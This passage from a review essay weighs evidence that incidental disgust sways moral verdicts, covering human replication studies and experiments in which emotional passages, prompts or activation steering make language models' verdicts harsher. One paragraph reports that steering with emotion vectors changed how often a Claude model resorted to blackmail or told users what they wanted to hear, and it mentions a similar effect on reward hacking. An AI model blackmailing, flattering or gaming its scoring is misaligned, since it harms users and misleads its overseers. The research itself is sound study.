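Ghelfi and colleagues tested the claim about taste by repeating the bitter-drink experiment in 11 samples at eight universities in the United States and Europe. Student researchers ran the sessions under faculty supervision, and outside reviewers checked their materials and a video of the procedure beforehand. In total, 1,137 people drank bitters, fruit punch or water and rated the same six acts as before. Each laboratory preregistered its own study, but the team planned the combined analysis after every author knew the result of at least one sample, so they describe it as only partly preregistered.

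The bitter drink disgusted people as intended: they rated it 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.95 for the punch and 1.36 for the water. But their moral judgments hardly differed. On a scale from 0 to 100, average wrongness was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The standardized effect of the bitter drink on harshness was 0.10 compared with water (interval -0.06 to 0.26) and -0.05 compared with punch (-0.19 to 0.09). Both effects in the original study were above 1.

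Comparing bitters with punch isolates disgust better than comparing bitters with water, because punch and bitters both have a strong flavour. A second analysis, which adjusted for political views and differences between the laboratories, did find significantly harsher verdicts after bitters than after water, by about 3 points in 100, but no significant difference between bitters and punch. If the 3-point difference is real, having a flavoured drink explains it as well as disgust does.

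The results from participants who had not guessed any part of the hypothesis do not clearly support Schnall's team. These participants averaged 72.4 after bitters and 67.9 after water, while suspicious participants showed a slight difference in the other direction. This pattern would fit the idea that people discount a feeling once they suspect where it comes from. But unsuspecting participants who drank punch averaged 72.2, practically the same as the bitters group. The bitter drink also made people more suspicious, so those who remained unsuspecting after bitters may have differed from those who remained unsuspecting after water, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison between them.

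The team also used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. They could rule out effects of 0.30 or more in either direction, but not an effect of 0.11 for bitters against water. With about 375 people in each of those groups, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. It therefore rules out an effect as large as the original, but does not settle whether Landy and Goodwin's much smaller estimate is right.

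Politics made no reliable difference either, although the study had few conservatives. The separate analysis of conservatives included only 142 people from five samples, and the interval for bitters against water ran from -0.58 to 1.00, which is too wide to be informative. *Exploring the Link between Taste and Morality*, a conference poster by Dalley, Stephen and colleagues (2020), also reports repeating the drink experiment and getting different results from the original, but its abstract gives no figures.

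### Clean hands and remembered disgust

Other replications tested whether feeling clean makes people judge more mildly, as might be expected if disgust makes them harsher. Schnall and two other colleagues had reported this effect in 2008. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both of the 2008 experiments with the original materials. They preregistered the work and chose samples large enough for a 99% chance of detecting the original effects. The journal's decision to publish did not depend on the results, which removes a common source of bias.

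In the first experiment, people unscrambled sentences containing either neutral words or words about cleanliness. In the second, everyone watched the *Trainspotting* scene and some then washed their hands. The groups' verdicts did not differ in either experiment. How much people attended to their bodily sensations, which Schnall's team thought decisive, made no difference either, although the questionnaire measuring it was not very reliable.

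| Experiment | Original effect | People | Effect in replication | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about cleanliness | -0.60 | 40 | -0.01 | 208 |
| Washing hands after a disgusting film | -0.85 | 43 | 0.01 | 126 |
| Bitter drink against water | 1.09 | 54* | 0.10 | 1,137* |
| Bitter drink against punch | 1.22 | 54* | -0.05 | 1,137* |
| Writing about a disgusting experience (Japan) | 0.88 | 78 | -0.03 to 0.05 | 498 |

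\* This figure is the total across all three drinks. A negative effect means milder verdicts after cleaning in the cleanliness experiments, and a positive effect means harsher verdicts after disgust in the others.

Schnall responded that statistical artefacts had hidden the effect, and the replicators disputed this in a rejoinder. Unlike in the original experiment, the sink in the replication stood outside the room where people judged the cases. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan doubt that this mattered, since both groups in the original had sat near the same sink.

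A more serious limitation is that the hand-washing study tests amplification only indirectly. All the participants watched the disgusting film and rated their disgust straight afterwards, before anyone washed. The researchers did not establish that washing reduced the feeling. If it did not, both groups were equally disgusted when they judged, and one would expect equal verdicts whether or not disgust affects moral judgment.

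The recall experiment, in which people write about something that disgusted them, is a more direct test. Johnson and a larger group of colleagues repeated it in 2016. Ghelfi and colleagues report that the 2016 study found no effect, even among people who attend closely to their bodies.

Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated a Japanese version online. They calculated an effect of 0.88 in the original, but found practically none for any type of act in their own study. Their manipulation check also failed, because people who had written about vomit or rotten food reported no more disgust than people who had written about an ordinary day at home. The check came at the end of the survey, after all the judgments, so some disgust may have faded by then. Either way, the study is better evidence that writing is a poor way of causing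 disgust online than that disgust has no effect on verdicts.

### A newer meta-analysis with a larger effect

In 2025 a second meta-analysis appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found that disgust was associated with harsher moral judgments and attitudes, with an average effect of 0.40 (interval 0.30 to 0.49). This is nearly four times Landy and Goodwin's estimate and comes from twice as many studies.

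Much of the gap comes from differences in what the studies measured. Forty of the 101 concerned trait disgust, or how easily a person feels disgust in general. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire and check whether people with high scores also judge more harshly. The average effect in these studies was 0.54, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. In the other 61, experimenters tried to change what people felt at the time, and the average effect was 0.30.

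A correlation between trait disgust and harsh moral judgement does not show that a bad smell would change anyone's verdict. The causation may run the other way, with harsh judges noticing other people's poor hygiene more often and so feeling disgust more often. Or some people may react strongly to everything, and Landy and Piazza found good evidence for this in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*. In a survey of 202 Americans, disgust sensitivity correlated about equally with harshness about moral offences (r = 0.30) and about imprudent acts that affect nobody else, such as eating junk food (r = 0.31). Proneness to anger correlated more strongly with harshness about the imprudent acts (r = 0.41). In further studies, disgust sensitivity also predicted lower ratings of other people's competence and more extreme opinions about aesthetics.

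The figure of 0.30 for induced disgust is still well above 0.11. One reason is that Salvo and colleagues used only published, English-language studies, which they acknowledge may have inflated their result. The fairer comparison is with the 0.17 that Landy and Goodwin found in published work. Salvo and colleagues also included a wider range of outcomes, such as political and religious attitudes, trust and guilt. When a study covered several kinds of offence, Landy and Goodwin averaged across them, whereas Salvo and colleagues selected one, often violations of authority because their theory ties these to disgust.

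The choice of studies also matters. Salvo and colleagues searched for work up to October 2021, but their list includes only the original bitter-drink experiment, with 54 people, and not the replication with 1,137 people published in 2020.

Their tests found no sign of publication bias, but combining the trait studies with the experiments could have hidden it. Publication bias usually appears as larger effects in smaller studies. The trait studies were much larger than the experiments, with about 279 people each compared with 115, and they also had larger effects. Combining the two therefore fills the top of the funnel plot with large studies showing large effects.

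Salvo and colleagues also sorted some of the studies by the direction of the disgust. The effect was largest, at 0.68, where people felt disgust towards others and then judged others. It averaged -0.03 in the eight studies where the disgust had no particular target and people judged somebody else, the arrangement closest to a bad smell in the room. This gives critics of the amplification hypothesis only weak support. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way, and the differences between the groups were no longer clearly significant once the team removed outlying studies.

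Disgust towards a person, unlike disgust at a drain, may already include disapproval, as a viewer's reaction to the addict in the film may, or it may be integral rather than incidental. A large effect in those studies is therefore compatible with incidental disgust having no effect.

### How large an effect could remain

It is no longer reasonable to believe that incidental disgust generally has a large effect on moral verdicts. The best estimates are between zero and about 0.1 standard deviations, and the upper ends of the main confidence intervals are around 0.2 or 0.3. In the bitter-drink replication, ratings within a group typically had a standard deviation of about 14 points on a 100-point scale. An effect of 0.11 would therefore move a verdict by about 1.5 points, compared with the 9 points reported in the hypnosis experiment that began this research.

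An effect of 1.5 points may well exist. No experiment described here had enough people to detect it reliably, so failing to find it does not prove that it is absent. Disgust may also affect a minority of people more strongly. Replications have given little support to the idea that these are people who pay more attention to their bodies, but attentional control and mindfulness have been tested much less, and Matsuo and colleagues left mindfulness out when they repeated the study that had proposed it. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?*, a primer published in 2025, treats the wider debate as open and sets out several ways of reconciling the findings.

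These results also provide little evidence about integral disgust, the kind an act itself provokes. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment on integral disgust in which participants judged a case where someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. If verdicts depended on which feeling was stronger, people who felt more disgust than sympathy should have rejected the incest. But participants' verdicts matched their beliefs about which choice would do less harm more closely than they matched either emotion.

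## The view that emotion biases models' verdicts as it was said to bias people's

Incidental disgust could affect language models even if it barely affects people. Models learn from text in which people use the same words, such as "filthy" and "rotten", for dirty things and for bad conduct. A disgusting passage might therefore make a model more likely to condemn an act, even though the model has no nausea to mistake for disapproval. Two recent studies test this idea most directly. Shaw and colleagues placed emotional passages and pictures before moral cases, while Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried to induce disgust in the model itself.

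### Thirty texts and thirty pictures

Shaw and colleagues started from situationism, the view that minor features of a situation strongly affect how people behave. In the experiments they cite, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. To look for a similar effect in models, they collected 30 texts and 30 pictures, each set split evenly among positive, neutral and negative items.

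Readers had rated the texts for pleasantness from 1 to 9, and Shaw and colleagues treated scores below 4 as negative, 4 to 6 as neutral and above 6 as positive. They removed stories with extreme events, a moral lesson or a mood that changed partway through. One of the positive texts describes a slow Saturday breakfast with coffee and a newspaper. The pictures, which showed no people or animals, came from a similar collection of rated photographs. A negative picture might show garbage, and a neutral one a wall.

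The researchers paired every text with every case from three collections:

- MoralChoice has short cases with two possible actions, and the model says which it would take. In 687 clear-cut cases one action is plainly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. In 680 ambiguous cases both actions break a moral rule.
- Norm Bank describes everyday conduct, which the model calls good, acceptable or wrong. The researchers used 500 situations.
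- r/AITA is the forum "Am I the Asshole". The model gives one of its five verdicts on each of 250 posts.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. They read the verdicts from the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters. For MoralChoice, they averaged over both orders of the answers. For the other two collections, they assigned letters to the verdicts at random.

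### Clear-cut choices

The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each model chose the better action in the clear-cut cases. The last two columns give the net shift in percentage points.

| Model | No text | Neutral text | Negative text | Negative against no text | Negative against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5 | 97.8 | 95.5 | -2.1 | -2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 75.1 | 66.0 | -30.2 | -9.1* |
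| Qwen3 4B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 95.4 | -2.9 | -3.4* |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.6 | -1.4 | -1.1 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The fall of 30 points comes from Llama alone, and most of it also occurred with texts that weren't unpleasant. Neutral texts lowered Llama's figure by 21 points, and positive texts, such as the one about breakfast, lowered it by 22. Only the 9-point difference between negative and neutral texts can count as an effect of negative content. For the other three models, negative texts lowered the figure by between one and three and a half points more than neutral ones did, and for Gemma and GPT-4.1 that difference could easily be chance.

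The neutral texts are especially important here because all four models started above 96%. Figures that high have little room to rise, so even random disturbance looks like a fall in moral behaviour.

In the ambiguous cases, neither action is clearly the moral one, so Shaw and colleagues interpret only the size of the shift, not its direction. Negative texts moved the probabilities by 11 to 20 points, but this is little evidence of a large effect of emotion, because neutral texts moved them by 10 to 20 points and the two figures differed by less than two points within each model.

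MoralChoice is also only an indirect test of harshness, because its questions are about what the model itself would do. If anything, a model that becomes more likely to choose to ignore an injured stranger is more tolerant of breaking rules, which is the opposite of what the amplification hypothesis predicts.

### Judging other people

Norm Bank is closer to the question because the model judges somebody else's conduct. For Norm Bank, the table shows the average probability of the verdict "It's wrong".

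| Model | No text | Neutral text | Negative text | Negative against no text | Negative against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3 | 46.7 | 99.7 | +48.5 | +53.1* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 | 51.7 | 75.4 | +31.2 | +23.7* |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2 | 43.1 | 80.7 | +24.4 | +37.5* |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 86.5 | +31.5 | +25.3* |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

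Every model judged much more harshly after a negative text, and reading a text first does not by itself explain this. Neutral text made Gemma and Qwen slightly more lenient, so for those two models the gap between negative and neutral text is even larger than the gap between negative text and no text.

The absolute shifts support the same conclusion. Neutral texts moved Gemma's probability of "wrong" by 29 points on average, but in both directions, so the net shift was only about -5. Negative texts produced absolute and net shifts of 48.5 points, which means that practically every verdict moved towards "wrong". The other three models also had net shifts nearly as large as their absolute shifts. General sensitivity to wording would not produce such a consistent direction. One unusual passage did not cause it either, since all ten negative texts raised the probability of "wrong" when Shaw and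 colleagues averaged over the models.

This is the best evidence that emotional text can make a model's verdicts harsher, but the effect is suspiciously large. Gemma gave "It's good" an average probability of 28% without any text and 0.1% after a negative text. It rated almost everything as wrong, including acts it would otherwise have rated as good, whereas under the amplification hypothesis, emotion makes people judge bad acts a little more severely.

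One possible explanation is that the model was partly judging the passage. For Norm Bank, Shaw and colleagues put the passage in the system prompt, immediately before the instruction to answer "good", "wrong" or "acceptable". In one negative passage, a drunk man grabs a stranger's sleeve, and a small model might answer "wrong" because of that. For MoralChoice, they put the passage in the question itself, and the shifts were much smaller. They did not vary the position within a single collection, so the difference could come from the position or from the kind of question.

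### Blame in forum quarrels

The results on r/AITA do not follow the same pattern. The table gives the probability, in per cent, of the two most common verdicts for neutral and negative texts.

| Model | Narrator at fault: neutral | Narrator at fault: negative | Other party at fault: neutral | Other party at fault: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.1 | 37.0 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.9 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 36.9 |
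| Qwen3 4B | 62.8 | 37.0 | 36.8 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 89.2 | 81.2 |

Only Qwen's shifts are statistically significant. It judged the people who wrote the posts more mildly, although it had become much harsher in its verdicts on Norm Bank. Among the rarer verdicts, GPT-4.1 chose "everyone is at fault" slightly more often.

The negative texts shifted Qwen's blame from the narrator to the person the narrator was complaining about, so calling this leniency would be misleading. On the forum, "not the asshole" means that the other person in the quarrel is to blame, and there is a separate verdict for cases where nobody is. Qwen gave that separate verdict a probability of practically zero throughout. The content of the texts may contribute to this shift, since in the published example an innocent "you" suffers because of somebody else, much as the narrators of these posts say they do.

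Shaw and colleagues suggest instead that the direction becomes less predictable in long posts, which already contain a lot of irrelevant material. Either way, anyone who claims that negative text makes models harsher has to specify whom the models judge more harshly.

### "Negative" does not mean disgusting

These experiments were not designed to isolate disgust. The database scores how unpleasant a text is, not which emotion it expresses, and an unpleasant text may be frightening or irritating instead. The drunk man's smell is disgusting, but the encounter with him is also threatening, and he behaves badly. The toilet scene from *Trainspotting* has the same weakness, because viewers may have disapproved of the addict. Another text seems to involve a roommate who does not care about cleanliness, so it also gives the reader someone to blame.

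The pictures are better in this respect because they show no people. The researchers tried them only on MoralChoice, with Gemma and with two models from the Llama and Qwen families that can process images. In the clear-cut cases, negative pictures lowered the probability of the better action by 1.4, 1.4 and 0.5 points compared with neutral ones, all statistically significant differences. So a very small effect remains when the material has less moral content, but it may be small because pictures influence these models less than words do.

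The reasons the models gave for their forum verdicts also show no sign of disgust in particular. Shaw and colleagues used a classifier to score these reasons for five kinds of moral concern, including purity. The scores typically changed by less than two points whichever text came first.

### Inducing disgust

Tak and colleagues included disgust among the emotions they tested. They used models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and induced each emotion in two ways.

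The first was an instruction to pretend to be a person with a certain feeling, usually with examples of what such a person would say. The researchers varied the intensity by adding words such as "highly". The second was steering. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell a model's activations for emotional Reddit comments from its activations for neutral ones, and used it to obtain a vector v for each emotion. They then changed the activations h in chosen layers as the model worked:

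new h = h + β × v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and β sets how strongly the researchers push in that direction. For the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, they changed layers 25 and 26 and mostly used a β of 35.

The moral cases involved harm, unfairness or violations of purity, and included the six that Wheatley and Haidt had used with hypnotized people. For each case the model rated its agreement with five statements from 1 to 5. They concerned whether the act was wrong, whether it deserved punishment, whether it was harmful, whether it would have bad consequences and whether the model would do it. The researchers then calculated:

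condemnation = ½ × (wrongness + punishment)

The condemnation score is the average of a model's ratings for wrongness and punishment, so a model that gives the man who eats his dead dog a 4 for wrongness and a 3 for punishment scores 3.5. The researchers presented the answer options both from "agree" to "disagree" and in reverse, in case the order mattered. They predicted in advance that disgust would raise the score.

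Tak and colleagues describe the increase as reliable across models, though the difference between instruction and steering varied from one model to another. They plot the size of the increase as Hedges' g with 95% intervals but describe only its direction in the text. Even an exact value of g would be hard to compare with the human figures, because the models always produced the most probable next word. Repeated runs would therefore not differ, and the spread used to calculate g comes mainly from differences between cases and between wordings.

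Disgust also left the pattern of verdicts largely unchanged. With or without it, the models condemned acts more when they rated them as more harmful. This looks more like amplification than what happened on Norm Bank, where Gemma came to judge nearly every act wrong.

However, the study compared condemnation under disgust only with condemnation in a neutral condition. It tested sadness on other ratings, such as harm and the model's own willingness to act, so it does not show whether sadness or fear would have raised condemnation just as much. In a separate test on legal cases, anger made Qwen3 4B recommend harsher punishment, which suggests that disgust is not the only emotion that makes models harsher.

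Harsher scores could also mean that the model had become more likely to agree with any statement, because agreeing with either statement in the condemnation score counts as a harsher verdict. Adding a statement such as "This act is acceptable" would separate the two explanations, but reversing the order of the answers does not.

More broadly, emotion has affected models' decisions as it affects people's in some cases but not others. Sadness and disgust led most models to reject unfair offers more often, as they have led people to do in some experiments. But anger often made models recommend more public assistance for people in hardship, while it made people recommend less. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much the models relied on stereotypes.

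### Is the model playing a part?

A model told to feel disgust may condemn people because it is playing a disgusted person. Tak and colleagues print reasoning from Qwen3 4B that shows the same kind of acting with fear. They told the model to pretend to be afraid and asked which of two actions was morally better. Option A would certainly save one life. Option B had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three.

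Option B saves at least three people whatever happens, so fear of a bad outcome is no reason to avoid it. The model calculated that B would save 3.5 lives on average and several times concluded that B was better. It still answered A, because "the user's initial instructions say to pretend to be in fear". It applied a theory of how frightened people choose, even though the theory made no sense in this case.

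Telling a model to feel an emotion also often affected it more than the real emotion affects people. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 4B to be even mildly afraid, it almost never chose a gamble over a guaranteed payment, however good the odds. Real fear makes people more cautious, but they still take the odds into account.

Disgust raises a further problem because the models' training data probably includes the claim that it makes people judge more harshly. Wheatley and Haidt's experiment is famous, and many papers and textbooks repeat its conclusion. A model that learned this association could reproduce the published result even if it isn't true of people. Tak and colleagues give a similar explanation for the results on unfair offers, since training data is likely to contain many descriptions of how emotions affect that game.

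Steering avoids the most obvious form of this objection, because the prompt no longer mentions an emotion or asks the model to play a part. The model's reasoning also looks different. When the researchers steered Qwen3 8B towards fear and asked it to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it wrote that it was shaking, then denied it, and repeatedly lost track of the question. Tak and colleagues call this "emotional thinking", as opposed to "thinking about emotion".

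But the disgust vector used for steering may also contain moral disapproval. It comes from the difference between disgusted and neutral comments on Reddit, where people who express disgust are often reacting to what somebody has done. If the vector does contain disapproval, adding it to the model's activations would make verdicts harsher directly, and the result wouldn't show that disgust itself biases them.

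The steered model may also be too confused to follow the question, which could produce odd ratings for many reasons. In the moral cases, its condemnation was still connected to harm, which is evidence against this. Steering with other vectors of the same strength, such as a sadness vector and a random one, would show how much of the effect depends on disgust.

### Emotion inside the model

The case for a real emotional bias would be stronger if models used something like an emotion when nobody was steering them. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes their method. The researchers had the model write short stories on 100 topics, with a character in each story feeling one of 171 emotions. The model could not use the emotion's name or synonyms,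 so it had to convey the emotion through events, actions and sensations. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the others. They also removed the main ways activations vary between neutral conversations.

The resulting vectors predicted which emotion a character was feeling in a story. Steering with them also changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or told users what they wanted to hear. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mention a similar effect on reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

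This makes an emotional bias in moral verdicts more plausible, because it shows that an internal representation of an emotion can change what a capable model does. In Nora's case, we would still need evidence that the passage about the drain activates the representation of disgust and keeps it active until the model judges her, and that this activation makes the verdict harsher. Blackmail and flattery are the model's own actions, so results about them are weak evidence of how it judges others.

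Barenholtz doubts that predicting a character's emotion, the first part of the evidence, requires a concept of emotion. He repeated the prediction with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. He averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 that another researcher had generated for 12 emotions with the same instructions.

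This crude method identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about a desperate man may never use the word "desperate", but it mentions arrest, unemployment and divorce, which tend to appear near that word in other texts. However, static vectors cannot reproduce the steering results, which Barenholtz accepts are more informative about the model itself.

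Other researchers have tried to remove the influence of vocabulary more directly. In *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, the input texts contain no emotion words, and the researchers vary the emotion they ask the model to express. The texts' content therefore can't explain the differences in activations, although the request still names or implies an emotion.

It is also unclear how distinct disgust is from other unpleasant emotions inside a model. Choi and Weber used activations from two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, to measure how easily a classifier could tell emotions apart. They then mapped the emotions, with similar ones close together. Disgust appeared in the same region as sadness and anger, and the maps broadly matched human ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. A vector labelled "disgust" may therefore partly represent general unpleasantness.

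### Sentiment that leaks into any answer

General unpleasantness, unconnected to morality, could account for much of what Shaw and colleagues found. The negative answer on Norm Bank is "It's wrong", and the negative option on MoralChoice is abandoning the victim of a hit-and-run. If unpleasant text makes unpleasant continuations more likely, a model will condemn other people more and also choose worse actions itself. It would be strange for a model to choose worse actions if the passages had made it stricter.

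Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, provide independent evidence of a similar effect. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "Her passion is", preceded by an unrelated sentence that was positive (a stranger pays a compliment), neutral (someone walks down a hallway) or negative (someone loses their keys). A separate program then scored the sentiment of what the model wrote next. When a small Llama model was given only "The painting reveals", it wrote about ancient civilizations. When a sentence about an angry phone call came first, it wrote about "a dark secret" in a husband's past.

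Köprü and colleagues call this expression leakage. They found it in Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, and negative sentences leaked more than positive ones. Shaw and colleagues also found their largest effects with negative text.

This view extends an earlier finding by Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024). In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, they found that the meaning of irrelevant details in a prompt influenced the answers of all 13 models they tested. For example, if a prompt says that someone likes yellow, a model may make that person a school bus driver.

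The measure of expression leakage has a weakness that the experiments on moral verdicts partly avoid. Köprü and colleagues count a leak whenever a continuation written with an added emotional sentence scores higher for that sentence's sentiment than the continuation written without any added sentence. Random variation alone would produce a higher score about half the time, so a leakage rate means little unless compared with 50%. They also test whether the scores rise overall, but they leave the neutral sentences out of the leakage rate, so the rate does not separate the effect of emotional text from the effect of adding any text. Some of the leakage may also be good writing, because a reader would expect an angry phone call to matter later in the story.

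Even if leakage explains the harsher verdicts, emotional wording still biases them, and the practical problem for someone who asks for advice while upset would be the same. But the bias would not be specifically moral, and it should appear just as strongly when the model reviews a restaurant or rates a film. Wheatley and Haidt recognised this possibility when they asked their hypnotized participants about shopping malls. Shaw and colleagues asked only moral questions, and say their results may be just one case of expression leakage.

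To measure the effect of disgust outside moral judgment, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B for the lowest price at which it would sell ordinary objects, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them.

| Condition | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Told to feel disgust | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Steered towards disgust | $4.12 | $10.14 |

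When told to feel disgust, the model valued everything almost 40% less. Pricing a mug isn't a moral judgment, so this effect isn't a moral one, and leakage would predict it. But the same effect would appear if the model were acting disgusted, or if its training data included the experiment this test is based on, in which disgust lowered both buying and selling prices. Under steering, by contrast, the model would sell for less but pay more. The two methods therefore don't seem to produce the same state, even though both made the models' moral verdicts harsher.

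## The view that emotional wording gives models a reason to judge differently

A passage about a flooded drain contains no information about Nora, so a judge who lets it change the verdict has made a mistake. But emotional wording inside the case may describe the person who acted or the harm they did. In one of Saim and Jiang's cases, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet, "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in another. The sad parent sounds reluctant, as if taking a step they thought necessary, while the relieved parent may just have wanted the arguments to stop. Many people would judge the two parents differently and could explain why.

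On this view, a stated feeling is evidence about the agent's attitude. It can suggest whether they cared about the person they affected, whether they knew they were doing harm and whether they would do it again. Vivid detail can be evidence of how serious the harm was. "He hit his brother" could mean anything from a shove to a broken jaw, but blood on the carpet makes a shove unlikely. Readers also tend to assume a writer includes a detail for a reason. If someone asks for a verdict on a quarrel and mentions that they walked away feeling joy, the joy seems to be part of what they want judged.

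A model that changes its verdict after such wording may therefore be interpreting the text correctly. But people can find a reason for almost any verdict. One of Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotized participants thought that Dan, who had done nothing wrong, seemed to be "up to something". Anyone who defends a model's shifts as reasonable needs a way to distinguish good reasons from rationalizations.

### A test for irrelevance

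One way to test this is to show the judge both versions side by side, with the facts of each listed in plain words, and ask for a verdict on each. If the verdicts still differ, and the judge can defend the difference by pointing to a fact that appears on only one list, the wording supplied a reason. If the verdicts match, the wording was irrelevant by the judge's own standards, and any difference between its verdicts when it saw the versions separately was an error.

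The table applies this test to Nora's case.

| Wording | What it adds to the list of facts | Would a careful judge defend a different verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The flooded drain before the case | Nothing about Nora | No |
| "Feeling disgust, she keeps the 80 euros" | Nora felt disgust | Perhaps, if she was disgusted at herself |
| Her fingers "claw out the money" | Nora was eager to take the money | Perhaps slightly |
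| The "greasy leather" of the wallet | The wallet was dirty | No |

The vivid version appears in two rows because one sentence can contain both a relevant detail and an irrelevant one.

A relevant detail can also have too much influence, and the same test can measure this. Suppose a model judges the versions in separate sessions and gives "wrong" a probability of 0.40 for the plain wording and 0.60 for the vivid wording. Side by side, it gives 0.40 and 0.45. The side-by-side judgments then support only 0.05 of the original 0.20 shift, and the other 0.15 is excess influence from the wording.

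The test has two weaknesses. First, whoever writes the lists must decide whether a feeling counts as a fact. It is safest to include the feeling but state it flatly ("Nora felt disgust"), so that the judge has the information without the emotional language. Second, showing a judge both versions reveals what the experimenter is studying. People may then make their verdicts more alike to look consistent, while a model may assume that the two versions call for different answers.

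The judge may also invent a defence. A second judge, who sees only the plain lists, can help detect this. If the second judge finds no reason to treat the cases differently, the first judge's defence is probably a rationalization. Even then, the test only measures judges against standards they already hold, so a judge who sincerely thinks that owners of greasy wallets deserve less consideration would pass it.

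### Twelve emotions in everyday cases

Saim and Jiang tested stated feelings using 4,678 short situations that divide opinion, taken from the forum "Am I the Asshole", and 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 added one positive and one negative emotion to each. The positive emotions were compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief, and the negative ones were anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness. Seven models rated the acceptability of every version from 1 to 7.

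In the forum cases, the models generally judged acts more acceptable after a positive emotion and less acceptable after a negative one. The average shifts across the seven models were +0.58 and -0.32 points. The small model Qwen-3-8B had the largest average shifts, at +1.21 and -1.15.

This pattern looks like the leakage of sentiment that could explain the effects of unrelated passages, except that some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse raised acceptability considerably even though it is unpleasant, and the pleasant emotions of relief and pride often lowered it. Saim and Jiang recalculated the shifts without relief and remorse. The table averages their figures over the seven models.

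| Added emotion | All six emotions | Without relief or remorse |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Negative | -0.32 | -0.63 |

The average effect of negative emotions nearly doubles when remorse is excluded, so remorse must have a strong opposite effect. This is good evidence that the models respond to more than how pleasant an emotion is. People tend to forgive someone who regrets what they did, and all four human raters in a small comparison also found acts more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse. Relief may count against a narrator because it suggests that they expected trouble and got away with it. A sensible reader would make the same associations, although a model could have learned them from text without weighing any reasons.

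The results for disgust are harder to defend. Saim and Jiang found that disgust and anger strongly lowered acceptability. When the narrator made an unreasonable claim, for example, disgust lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rating by 1.38 points and anger by 1.08. The researchers connect this with a theory that disgust and anger are responses to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and so indicate that somebody has done wrong. But the narrator is the one who feels disgusted. If the feeling indicates that another person behaved badly, it should make the narrator's response easier to excuse. It would count against the narrator if it showed contempt for someone innocent, but a two-word phrase is not enough to tell which is the case. The human raters disagreed about anger and disgust, and neither emotion shifted their judgments in a consistent direction.

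### Claims about what someone deserves

The 1,008 claims about what people deserve test relevance better than the forum cases. They come in groups of four with almost identical wording, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, or because the narrator cheated on him. Whether an anniversary entitles someone to dinner hardly depends on their mood, so if models used feelings only as evidence about the agent, feelings should affect their judgments less here than in the forum cases.

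Averaged over the seven models, positive emotions raised ratings by 0.50 points and negative emotions lowered them by 0.54. Negative emotions also lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones. In Qwen-3-30B, anger lowered the ratings of reasonable claims by about two points out of seven. These shifts look more like bias than the effect of remorse does. A defender of the view could reply that the models rated acceptability, and that an angry demand is less acceptable than a calm one even when the claim is reasonable. That may justify a small difference, but two points is a large drop for a change of tone.

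In the paper, emotion reversed the order in which models rated reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of the groups. The 20% rate comes from Llama-3.1-8B after negative emotions, and the rate was only 3% in some models. The paper counts any change in the sign of the difference between the two average ratings as a reversal, so the rate includes groups where the emotion produced a tie and groups that the model ordered wrongly before the emotion and correctly after it. Emotion may have led a model to prefer the unreasonable claims in well under 20% of the groups.

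Models also rated the two kinds of claim more similarly after a negative emotion in 30% to 58% of groups. The limits of the rating scale could explain part of this. A claim rated 5.5 has more room to fall than one rated 2, so a general drop in ratings will narrow the gap even if the model still distinguishes between the two kinds.

### Problems with the comparison

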